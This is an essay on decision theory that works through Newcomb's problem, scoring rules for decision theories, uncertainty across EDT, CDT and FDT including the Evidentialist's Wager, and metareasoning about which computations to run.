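The equation for the forecast includes the theory, because the theory might show in an agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity. It leaves out the act, because the forecast comes first. The theory can now affect the agent's payout through the forecast as well as through the act, which violates the assumption of no direct effect. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore no longer apply.

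Sjölander still assumes correct models. Setting A to 1 adds x to U whatever the forecast, so CDT and PDT agents two-box. (The sentence introducing this result in his paper has "CDT or EDT", but the equation below it correctly has CDT and PDT.) EDT agents one-box if two-boxers are more likely than one-boxers to get a "two-boxing" forecast, by a difference in probability of more than x/z, which is 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the difference is 0.98.

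The score of a theory d is

E(U(d)) = x × p(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − p(F(d) = 1))

where A(d) and F(d) are the act and the forecast that would result from setting the theory to d. Write Δ for p(F(CDT) = 1) − p(F(EDT) = 1), which is how much more likely a "two-boxing" forecast becomes if we set the theory to CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains x from the act and loses zΔ through the forecast, so it outscores EDT exactly when Δ is less than x/z, or 0.001.

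| Predictor | Chance of "two-boxing" forecast under CDT | Same chance under EDT | Δ | CDT's score | EDT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the theory with 99% accuracy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Slightly affected by the theory | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Not affected by the theory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The chance of 0.5 in the bottom row is only an example. If the theory has no effect on the forecast, CDT wins by $1,000 whatever the chance is.

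We can't infer which row we are in from a predictor's accuracy. Suppose education strongly affects which theory agents follow, and the predictor looks only at education. It could be right 99% of the time in the existing population, and EDT agents would one-box because of that record. But if someone changed an agent's theory without changing its education, the forecast would stay the same and often be wrong. Neither EDT nor CDT uses Δ to choose an act, so EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box in all three rows.

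These comparisons also assume that two theories have the same effect on the forecast if they make everyone choose the same act. FDT would then score the same as EDT. Sjölander acknowledges that this might be false, because CDT agents could be harder to read than PDT agents even though both two-box. The assumption would certainly be false for the predictor at the end of the previous section, which rewarded agents for having "FDT" in a slot whatever they did. The equations can represent that predictor, since D directly affects F, but we would have to work out each theory's score separately.

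A theory that randomises can do better than both EDT and CDT. Suppose a predictor leaves the opaque box empty only for agents that are more likely than not to two-box. An agent that tosses a fair coin then finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box every time and takes the extra $1,000 half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. Nozick ruled this out in his original version of Newcomb's problem by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises.

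### What the score measures

Sjölander complains that authors on both sides declare that a theory gets Newcomb's problem right without defining good performance for a theory. His score is clear and applies to every theory in the same way, but it may not measure rationality.

A defender of CDT can accept every number in the table. E(U(d)) is the causal expected utility of setting D to d, so a policy-maker who follows CDT would use it too, as the designer in the first section did when writing "EDT" in the interpreter's slot. The defender can still deny that the score determines which act is rational. When the predictor reads the theory, EDT gains $980,000 over CDT through the forecast and loses $1,000 through the act, for a net lead of $979,000. On this view, the $980,000 is a reward for having a trait, and leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake that agents with the trait happen to make.

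If we instead hold the forecast fixed and compare the acts, two-boxing automatically earns $1,000 more, and a one-boxer will say that this assumes the conclusion. Sjölander grants that the right score depends on one's perspective. He chooses the policy-maker's perspective, which is reasonable for anyone designing or training agents, but that choice doesn't settle what an agent should do once it has a theory and faces the boxes.

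### Predictors that cannot read the theory

Neal's case for two-boxing depends on predictors that sort people into categories using ordinary facts. One such category is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. The predictor learns how often people in each category one-box by convincing a sample of them that they are facing a real Newcomb's problem, which requires some deception.

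In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. By randomising some of its forecasts, the predictor can correctly predict 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This is easily accurate enough for EDT to favour one-boxing.

A little experimental evidence suggests that such predictions are possible. Neal discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program, which didn't actually exist, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers about Prisoner's Dilemma games. For stakes of around a dollar, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have been right about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule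 using the same 40 people.

These predictors rely on whatever influences the participant shares with people who chose earlier. They can't observe the participant's deliberation or look up a stored theory. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet, with a predictor that might be using library records or bowling scores. He thinks a participant who knew exactly how these influences worked would plainly take both boxes. Since this holds however the influences work, a participant who doesn't know how they work should also take both boxes.

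To support this, Neal describes a smoking problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rules. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows from a randomised trial that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Smokers still get cancer more often, because people with the lesion tend to use a rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. In Sjölander's equations, this amounts to adding G to the equation for D. Neal thinks it is still right to smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. Eells had dismissed cases like this, arguing that a lesion couldn't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this argument works only if nobody has made mistakes about decision theory, and the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many people have.

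The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects the inference from what participants should choose when they know the causes to what they should choose when they don't. Their choice is a sign of what is in the box only until they learn how the influences work. Ahmed sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations.

In a case of John Pollock's, a gene explains the predictor's success, half of people have each of its two variants, and the participant can take a genetic test before choosing. With an 80% accurate predictor, an EDT agent expects $800,000 from one-boxing without the test. If it takes the test, it will two-box whatever the result, for an average of $501,000. It would therefore refuse even a free test. Neal suggests that an EDT agent in the parallel smoking case would pay for a test, but the same arithmetic indicates that it wouldn't. Anyone who thinks free information can't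 hurt a rational agent will count this against EDT.

Whether CDT gets the better score in Neal's cases depends on what information the predictor uses. If it uses only height and birthplace, changing an adult's decision theory won't change the forecast, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores higher. Earlier answers about Prisoner's Dilemma games may partly result from a person's way of making decisions, so changing their theory could change a forecast based on those answers. Shafir and Tversky's rule would have forecast two-boxing for 71% of two-boxers and 30% of one-boxers, a gap of 0.41. With the usual sums of money, EDT would outscore CDT if changing people's theory produced even one four-hundredth of that gap. This doesn't affect Neal's argument for two-boxing, which concerns what the act can change once the predictor has filled the box.

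He also describes an "impersonal" problem in which the score and the individual's interest diverge completely. The predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people would one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. Those who consider themselves typical will think that their own choice is probably the majority's, so EDT favours one-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

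Suppose we set everyone's theory before the predictor estimates the majority. Everyone gets $1,000,000 if that theory is EDT and $1,000 if it is CDT. But if we change the theory of one person who isn't in the predictor's sample, that person does $1,000 better with CDT. A policy-maker should promote EDT here, while an individual who cares only about money should hope to be a CDT agent among EDT agents. Sjölander's equations don't cover this case because he treats agents as acting independently and leaves their interactions to future research.

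Neal applies CDT to a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. If participants assign a probability of one half to being the simulation and care about what the real participant gets, he calculates the causal gain from one-boxing as ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, because the simulation's choice causes the forecast. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human so well. A program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy and run in advance, but he leaves open whether the right choice for such a program is the same as for a human.

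### What the agent controls

In these equations, the theory and subjective model of an agent that follows EDT or CDT determine its act. A CDT agent compares one-boxing with two-boxing even though, given its model, it is certain to two-box. We might wonder whether one-boxing was ever an option.

In *Objects of Choice* (2020), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defines what an agent can do in terms of its beliefs and desires. He calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says that an agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. For example, a hiker at a junction can go left or right, because their beliefs and desires lead to a decision about which way to go. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want. This definition doesn't require the agent to be unpredictable.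 Schwarz points out that people use decision theory in artificial intelligence and take for granted that an agent's design and inputs determine what it does.

By this test, the CDT calculator from the first section can one-box, because it would one-box if it believed that the predictor would fill the box after seeing its choice. The lookup table has no beliefs or desires to vary, so it has no options in this sense. The test varies an agent's beliefs and desires but holds its theory fixed, so the theory is ordinarily outside the agent's control. An agent can change its theory only if some decision it could make would write to the slot where the theory is stored.

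Under Sjölander's definitions, the agent should pick the best act, but the definitions don't specify which acts count as options or how the agent should describe them. Schwarz shows that specifying this is harder than it looks. Suppose an agent believes that it can do A or B, when it can actually do A or C, and A has the lowest expected utility of the three. It would be wrong to recommend B, which the agent can't do, and also wrong to recommend C, which it doesn't know about.

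A description of an action can contain too much information. Someone finds berries that may be blueberries or may be poisonous. If they are blueberries, "eat a blueberry" correctly describes something the person can do, but its expected utility leaves out the risk of poison. "Take the opaque box with $1,000,000 in it" is a bad description of one-boxing for the same reason.

Options can also specify too little. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent is rewarded for closing its eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. Since it has decided to keep them open, it thinks that if they did close, it would probably be unintentionally. "Close my eyes" then has a high expected utility, though an agent that chose it would be punished. Similarly, if the environment rewards two-boxing differently depending on which stored theory produced the choice, "two-box" is too vague to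 be an option.

Schwarz sets out three conditions that options should meet. The agent must be able to make each option true, every available decision must correspond to an option, and no option may be a vaguer version of another. He argues that no ordinary description of an agent's acts or intentions always meets such conditions. He proposes giving the agent a special set of "virtual" options that correspond to its possible decisions without describing them. The labels "one-box" and "two-box" in the previous section's program are a bit like virtual options, because the program returns a label that doesn't describe the movement that follows.

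### The decision as a cause

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn thinks the agent controls more than its act. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think causal theorists were being self-pitying when they complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. He now argues that CDT itself favours one-boxing.

Spohn separates the act from the agent's decision situation, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that leads to an intention. This node covers roughly what Sjölander divides between D and M, plus the agent's utilities. Spohn calls a graph that includes this node reflexive, because in it the agent represents its own deciding.

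Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if it finds that you intend to drink, you keep the money whether or not you do. If you wait until noon to decide, the scan is over and you have no reason to drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. Spohn concludes that it is rational to decide to drink, and then to drink without reconsidering.

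He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

```
decision situation → act → money
decision situation → forecast → money
```

In Eells's version, an unknown earlier cause affects both the forecast and the decision situation, and an agent two-boxes if it knows its own decision situation. In Spohn's version, the decision situation itself influences the forecast, so if the predictor is accurate, deciding to one-box causes a much larger expected gain than deciding to two-box.

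Spohn also wants this result to hold in an ordinary graph without the decision node, and he gets there in two steps:

1. Remove the decision node, and draw an arrow from the act to each of the node's other effects. Here the only one is the forecast.
2. Delete any arrows that lead into the act, as the do-operator does.

This leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier forecast. Spohn, who doesn't believe in backward causation, treats the arrow as a trace of the common cause he removed. An agent that maximises expected utility in this graph will one-box.

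The agent's choice depends on the direction of that arrow. Spohn's general method for removing a node draws arrows forward in time, so here the arrow would run from the forecast to the act. The second step would then delete it, and the agent would two-box. Spohn makes an exception for the effects of a decision, arguing that it shouldn't matter whether such an effect happens before or after the act. A two-boxer can agree that the timing shouldn't matter and conclude that there should be no arrow in either case, since the act causes neither effect.

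Sjölander, Spohn, and Levinstein and Soares can all accept the same causal facts about the predictor, but they disagree about what a deliberating agent sets. Sjölander's Newcomb model has a similar structure to Spohn's, since D affects both the act and the forecast, but his CDT agent sets only the act, A, and leaves D to the policy-maker. Spohn's agent sets its decision, and Levinstein and Soares's agent sets the output of its algorithm.

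Spohn doesn't accept evidential reasoning in general. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks someone with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer, by a route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

Spohn's account has most trouble with people who first hear of Newcomb's problem when they are already in front of the boxes. He suggests that a rational person has had a commitment to one-boxing all along and discovers it by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before they have considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they have long held and come to the opposite conclusion. Schwarz's test also counts against Spohn here, because nothing the agent decides in front of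 the boxes would bring about an earlier commitment. The toxin puzzle passes the test, since the decision comes before the scan.

An agent with an explicitly stored theory fits Spohn's description better than a person does. An interpreter with "EDT" in its slot is committed to one-boxing before it encounters the problem, and a predictor could find that commitment in the slot. But if a programmer filled the slot, the commitment was the programmer's decision. It was the interpreter's own decision only if the interpreter could write to the slot before the predictor examined it.

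## Holding several decision theories with different degrees of confidence

The interpreter's slot holds the name of one decision theory, so whoever fills it has to take a side in an unresolved debate. An agent that is unsure which theory is right could instead store a credence for each one, meaning its probability that the theory is correct. The slot then becomes a short table C, with entries such as 0.7 for CDT and 0.3 for EDT, and the agent chooses by a weighted sum:

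```
choose(C, M, U):
    for each act a:
        score[a] = sum over theories d of C[d] × value(d, M, U, a)
    return the act with the highest score
```

Each theory's routine must now return a number for every act instead of a single act, and the numbers from different theories must be on the same scale.

Nozick suggested a sum of this kind in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), after noticing that people's answers to Newcomb's problem change with the amounts in the boxes. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, presents the sum as a response to our lack of full confidence in either answer. But MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues point out in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that Nozick's weights measure each theory's normative force. Nozick thought both theories have some, so an agent that knew everything about decision theory would still use both weights.

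The philosopher William MacAskill treats the weights as credences that an agent should revise when it encounters a good argument for one side. He outlined this approach on LessWrong in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (wdmacaskill, 2013) and developed it in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2016).

### Working out the weighted sum

Suppose an agent has credence c in EDT and gives the rest to CDT. With the standard sums and a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 under EDT and behind by $1,000 under CDT. It gets the higher score if

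979,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

which is true whenever c is above about 0.00102. An agent that is 99.8% confident in CDT therefore still one-boxes.

More generally, let x be the amount in the transparent box and z the possible prize in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes if 0.98cz > x.

| Transparent box | Opaque prize | One-boxing's lead under EDT | Two-boxing's lead under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
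|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 |
| $1,000 | $10,204 | $9,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| $1,000 | $2,041 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| $979,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $979,000 | 0.999 |

An agent with credence one half in each of EDT and CDT switches to two-boxing when the opaque prize falls below about $2,041. If it faced the problems in the top and bottom rows of the table on the same day, it would one-box in the first and two-box in the second, although EDT favours one-boxing in both and CDT favours two-boxing in both.

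### Why judgements might shift with the stakes

MacAskill thinks that people already judge cases this way. In one of his examples, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor forecast one-boxing. It seems reckless to risk the cure for some gum. In another, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either nothing or a million doses and the gum. It seems wrong to leave the transparent box behind. Neither EDT nor CDT alone gives both answers, but a weighted sum of the two does. MacAskill and colleagues also report that in a study they helped run, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

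MacAskill uses the same idea to explain conflicting intuitions about two well-known cases. In the smoking lesion problem, most people's intuition is to smoke, as CDT recommends. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. CDT favours pressing because he would like a world without psychopaths and is almost sure that he isn't one. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, and the common intuition is that he shouldn't press it.

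One set of credences could produce both answers. Suppose, for illustration, that smoking has a utility of 1, cancer has a utility of −100, and smokers are ten percentage points more likely to get cancer because of the lesion. Abstaining is then better by 9 under EDT and worse by 1 under CDT, so someone would abstain only with a credence in EDT above 10%. For Paul, suppose a world without psychopaths has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of −100. He thinks there is a 0.1% chance that he is a psychopath, which would rise to 95% if he pressed the button. Pressing is worth about 0.9 under CDT and about −95 under EDT, so a credence in EDT of just under 1% is enough to stop him. Someone with a credence of 5% would smoke and not press the button. But with other utilities the same person might do the opposite, which makes it easy to fit this explanation to the intuitions afterwards.

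In a comment on wdmacaskill's post, Yudkowsky suggested a simpler explanation of the second cure case, that people can't quite believe in a perfect predictor even when told to. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing saves an expected 990,000 lives and two-boxing saves 1,010,000, so EDT favours two-boxing, as CDT does. The two theories disagree in this case only if the predictor is almost infallible. The bottom row of the table is a better test because the theories disagree there even at 99% accuracy.

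People may also be unsure whether their choice affects what is in the box. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recommends taking both boxes if you know that your choice has no causal effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if you can't rule out an effect. Suppose a convinced causal theorist gives probability q to some trick by which the choice affects the contents as strongly as the predictor's record suggests. This person one-boxes if 0.98qz > x, which is the earlier condition with q in place of c. Changing the stakes therefore can't show whether someone is unsure about decision theory or about the boxes.

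The two kinds of doubt belong in different parts of an agent's internal state. The probability q is part of the subjective model, and the credence c is in the table of theories. Evidence that the predictor sealed the box yesterday should reduce q to almost zero but should not change c.

An agent might also treat its own choice as evidence about which theory is right, for instance if it thinks similar agents' choices are a guide to what is rational. wdmacaskill distinguishes a causal version of his rule, which ignores such evidence, from an evidential version, which uses the credences the agent would have after each act. He reports a case in which the evidential version favours two-boxing even though two-boxers do worse on average, so the usual complaint that causal theorists end up poor applies to that version.

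### The Evidentialist's Wager

So far the agent has cared only about what is in its own boxes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent that cares about everyone should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it is much more confident in CDT. Their argument has three premises:

1. Well-informed experts disagree, so nobody should be nearly certain of CDT.
2. In a large universe, many other agents reason similarly and face similar problems. The agent's choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes under EDT. It doesn't cause their choices, so the stakes under CDT stay the same.
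3. An agent that is unsure between theories should hedge, choosing the option that does best on the theory with much higher stakes unless its credence in that theory is very low.

A moral version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the argument. The transparent box contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. Under EDT, with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing. An agent with 1% credence in EDT would two-box, because 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1.

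Suppose there are n other agents facing the same problem, and that one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point. Each agent adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to one-boxing's lead under EDT. The agent with 1% credence needs a lead of 99 lives, and 8.8 + 0.088n reaches 99 when n is 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a conservative requirement, because Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length.

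A selfish agent can ignore the Wager, because it doesn't care what is in other people's boxes. An altruist has more reason to worry about which agents its choice is correlated with. Some might tend to two-box when the altruist one-boxes. Others might reason as the altruist does but want the opposite outcomes, so their success would be bad by the altruist's standards. If such agents outnumber the rest, EDT itself favours two-boxing, and the weighted sum still follows EDT. MacAskill and colleagues think that correlated agents probably outnumber anti-correlated ones, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence.

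The Wager needs a reason to expect more helpful agents than harmful ones, because the stakes under EDT depend on what the agent expects. It isn't enough that exactly equal numbers would be a coincidence. Suppose the agent thinks that helpful agents are just as likely to outnumber harmful ones by a million as to be outnumbered by a million. It is then certain that the numbers are unequal, but the expected surplus is zero, so the other agents add nothing to the stakes. The agent has one piece of evidence, since it knows of one mind, its own, that combines its way of reasoning with its values. It is hard to say how far this generalises to distant aliens or future digital minds.

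If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many exact copies of the agent. The copies save infinitely many lives whether they all one-box or all two-box, so we can't rank the totals with ordinary arithmetic. MacAskill and colleagues use a principle from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, under which one act is better than another if it has higher expected value in every region centred on the agent beyond a certain size. As the region grows, one-boxing's lead under EDT grows without limit while two-boxing's lead under CDT stays at one life, so any credence in EDT above zero favours one-boxing once the region is large enough.

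The principle has the awkward consequence that moving the same people to different places, with nobody better or worse off, can reverse which act is best. However, avoiding this consequence tends to leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager.

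### Whether the theories share a scale

The weighted sum adds a number from EDT to a number from CDT, which makes sense only if a unit means the same under both. Matching units is a serious problem for moral theories, since nobody knows how to convert a broken promise under one theory into units of happiness under another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is much easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so the agent can use one utility function for both.

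Using a single scale of utility for both EDT and CDT is simple for the interpreter, which stores its utilities separately from the theory. It is harder if utilities only describe preferences, because EDT and CDT agents have different preferences. MacAskill and colleagues address this with a representation theorem by James Joyce that covers both theories. The theorem uses an agent's preferences on the supposition that something is true. The two theories disagree about what follows from supposing an act, but they agree about supposing a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", because that changes nothing. Preferences on that supposition are enough to fix a single scale.

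One could still object that this scale favours EDT unfairly, just as a common scale can favour total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, over average utilitarianism. If we set the scales of these two views to agree in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people an extra unit of welfare for everyone counts a billion times more under the total view, and the average view hardly ever affects a decision.

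MacAskill and colleagues reply that a shared scale sometimes gives CDT the higher stakes. In their example, the agent chooses between boxes with $10,000 and a possible $20,000 for charity. Its evil twin makes a perfectly correlated choice with half the money, for a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces one-boxing's lead under EDT to $4,800, while two-boxing's lead under CDT is $10,000. (EDT's figure is only $9,600 even without the twin, so the twin isn't needed to make the point.)

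Another way to compare the theories is to rescale each one's values so that its best and worst acts always differ by 1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then ahead by 1 under EDT and two-boxing by 1 under CDT, so the agent one-boxes if its credence in EDT is above one half. The size of the prize no longer matters as long as the theories disagree. This removes EDT's advantage, but also the sensitivity to stakes that motivated the weighted sum.

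The agent could instead equalise the theories over a whole set of problems. If the set contains only the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, each theory's gaps add up to $980,000, so no rescaling is necessary. If it contains only the top row, each dollar under CDT has to count 979 times as much as a dollar under EDT. The agent's choice in front of the boxes would then depend on which other problems were in the set. That seems hard to justify, so the shared utility function is the more natural choice for EDT and CDT.

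### Limiting a theory with huge stakes

If the theories share a scale and the population is large, the stored credences can stop mattering. In the moral version of Newcomb's problem, ten billion agents with the same one-point correlation raise the advantage of one-boxing under EDT to about 880 million lives. An agent with a credence in EDT of just over one in a billion will then one-box, as it would if it were certain of EDT, even though it is almost certain of CDT.

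Yudkowsky asked wdmacaskill whether this would leave an agent open to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment and the agent pays because the chance of getting the reward isn't quite zero. wdmacaskill replied that any attempt to account for uncertainty about norms has this problem. He suggested that if the right response in ordinary decisions is a theory with bounded values, the rule for combining theories should be bounded too.

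A simple bound would cap how much any theory can favor one act over another. If the cap were 50 lives, the altruist would need a credence in EDT above 1/51, or about 2%, to choose the act EDT favors, no matter how many correlated agents there were. But the altruist would then treat a difference of 50 lives the same as one of 50 billion, and neither theory determines where to set the cap.

### Including other kinds of theory

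MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument also supports following FDT over CDT, because FDT also takes account of correlations between agents. FDT evaluates whole policies, so to include it in the table, the agent has to derive a value for each act. One way is to give each act the value of the best policy that includes it. In Transparent Newcomb with a full box, one-boxing then gets $990,010 and two-boxing gets $11,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by only $1,000, so an agent with just 1% credence in FDT one-boxes and leaves the visible $1,000. Both theories use the same utilities, but FDT's figures are averages calculated from before the agent saw the box, while CDT's are calculated from after, so it isn't obvious that they can be added together.

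Theories that don't maximise expected utility are harder to include. A cautious rule might choose the act with the best worst outcome. In Newcomb's problem that act is two-boxing, because it guarantees $1,000. Entering the rule's worst outcomes in the sum as if they were expected values would treat $1,000 more in the worst case as worth the same as $1,000 more on average, which a follower of the rule needn't accept. Other rules only divide acts into permitted and forbidden, so they give no measure of the stakes.

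Such decision rules are common where an agent has a range of probabilities for an outcome rather than a single probability. *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, a master's thesis by van Capelleveen (2022), argues that agents shouldn't take account of their uncertainty among these rules at all.

Bostrom's "parliamentary" model can handle theories that don't share a common scale. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. EDT's delegates might give up the problem in the bottom row of the table in exchange for the one in the top row, so the outcome can reflect the stakes without anyone adding up values. wdmacaskill considers this unnecessary for EDT and CDT, where a weighted sum is available. The model also requires an agent to store what each theory would trade and to know in advance which problems it will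 face.

### Acting on the most credible theory

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The agent can keep its table of credences but uses it only to decide which theory's name goes in the interpreter's slot. This approach needs no common scale, can include theories that only classify acts as permitted or forbidden, and prevents an unlikely theory from determining the choice just because it assigns high stakes. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against this view and in favour of a weighted sum whenever one is possible.

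MacAskill and colleagues describe a case that is awkward for the rule of following the theory one has most credence in. The transparent box contains $980,000, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 99% accurate. One-boxing and two-boxing are both worth $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is $980,000 better under CDT. An agent with 90% credence in EDT seems to have every reason to two-box, but EDT, its favourite theory, is indifferent. Letting the second most credible theory break ties would resolve this case, but not one where the transparent box contains $979,000. EDT then favours one-boxing by $1,000, so an agent with 51% credence in EDT one-boxes, although it thinks there is a 49% chance that this is a $979,000 mistake.

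If an agent acts only on its favourite theory, its choices also depend on how we count theories. Suppose an agent gives 40% to EDT and 60% to CDT, and then learns that CDT has an updateful and an updateless version. If it gives 30% to each version, EDT becomes its favourite theory and it starts to one-box in Newcomb's problem, even though both versions of CDT favour two-boxing there. The confidence-weighted sum of the theories' values doesn't change, because the two versions assign the same values in that problem.

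The views also differ on the value of finding out which theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that settles the question. An agent that evaluates the purchase by its favourite theory won't buy the book, because that theory already favours a particular act and the agent would only lose $5. An agent that weighs CDT and EDT equally would one-box without the book, given the standard Newcomb sums. If it reads the book, it has a 50% chance of learning that CDT is right and gaining $1,000 by two-boxing, so the book is worth $500 to it.

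These cases favour the weighted sum when theories share a scale and the stakes are moderate. My Favourite Theory looks better when the scale is arbitrary or an unlikely theory would otherwise settle every choice. MacAskill and colleagues accept that an agent shouldn't give My Favourite Theory a credence of zero, so the agent may also be unsure how to combine theories.

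## Selecting which procedure to run, and the regress this starts

To choose by a credence-weighted sum, an agent has to run every stored theory's routine on every problem. This can be wasteful or impossible. For example, with twenty yes-or-no observations, an agent running an updateless theory would have to compare a number of rules that is over 300,000 digits long. An agent with limited time has to treat its procedures as tools, each with computational requirements and a track record, and pick one for the problem at hand. It keeps the others in storage, so this is less drastic than permanently replacing a procedure.

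### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computation or procedure to run. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard account in 1991, treating each computation as an act that uses resources and may bring a benefit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) separates the object-level decision about what to do in the world from the meta-level decision about what to work out first.

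*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the meta-level decision as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards on the way:

- The state b is what the agent believes as a result of its computations so far.
- The actions are further computations, or stopping to act.
- Each computation c changes the agent's beliefs and has a reward of −cost(c).
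- Stopping earns the reward of the act that looks best at that point.

The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs c and then continues optimally, minus the utility lost to all the computing this involves. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between acts A and B. A heuristic that uses almost no resources values A at 60 and B at 44. The figure for B is an average, because the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that B is worth 100 and a 70% chance that it is worth 20. Running a planner would show which value is correct, but would use resources worth 10. The agent would then take B if it is worth 100 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. This is 12 more than the agent would get by taking A, so the planner's net value is 12 − 10 = 2.

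The agent can also run a quick test that reduces its payoff by 2. The test rules out B in half of the cases where B is worth 20, and never when B is worth 100. If the test does not rule B out, B's expected value rises to about 57, which is still below 60.

| Plan | Average value of the act | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the heuristic | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Run the planner | 72 | 10 | 62 |
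| Run the test, then act | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Run the test, then the planner if B survives | 72 | 8.5 | 63.5 |

The test alone can't change the agent's act, so an agent that looks only one computation ahead will never run it. But the best plan starts with the test because it often makes running the planner unnecessary. This is why the definition includes the computations that follow.

The 30% in this example is a probability for the result of a calculation the agent hasn't done. Standard probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so an agent that knew the planner's inputs should already be certain of the planner's output. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's own view that time-limited estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". An agent can still calculate with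 such estimates, but the usual arguments for maximising expected utility no longer clearly apply to them.

Another difficulty arises if the tools are rival decision theories. The value of a computation depends on how much it improves the decision, and the theories differ on what counts as an improvement. In Newcomb's problem, switching from two boxes to one gains $979,000 under EDT and loses $1,000 under CDT, so whether the EDT routine is worth running depends on which theory the agent uses to evaluate it. The account works best for choosing among ways of approximating a single criterion, such as the heuristic and the planner. It also implies that in ordinary problems where EDT, CDT and FDT agree, the agent should ignore the dispute and run whichever takes the least computation.

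### How hard the selection is

Finding the best plan was easy with four plans, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that it is hard in general. They show this with three problems that most metareasoning systems would have to solve in some form.

In one problem, an agent divides computing time among several tasks. For example, a newspaper company has until 5am to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4 units. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tasks grows, and most computer scientists doubt that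 one exists. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before, but algorithms often break this condition because they begin with a set-up phase that brings no improvement.

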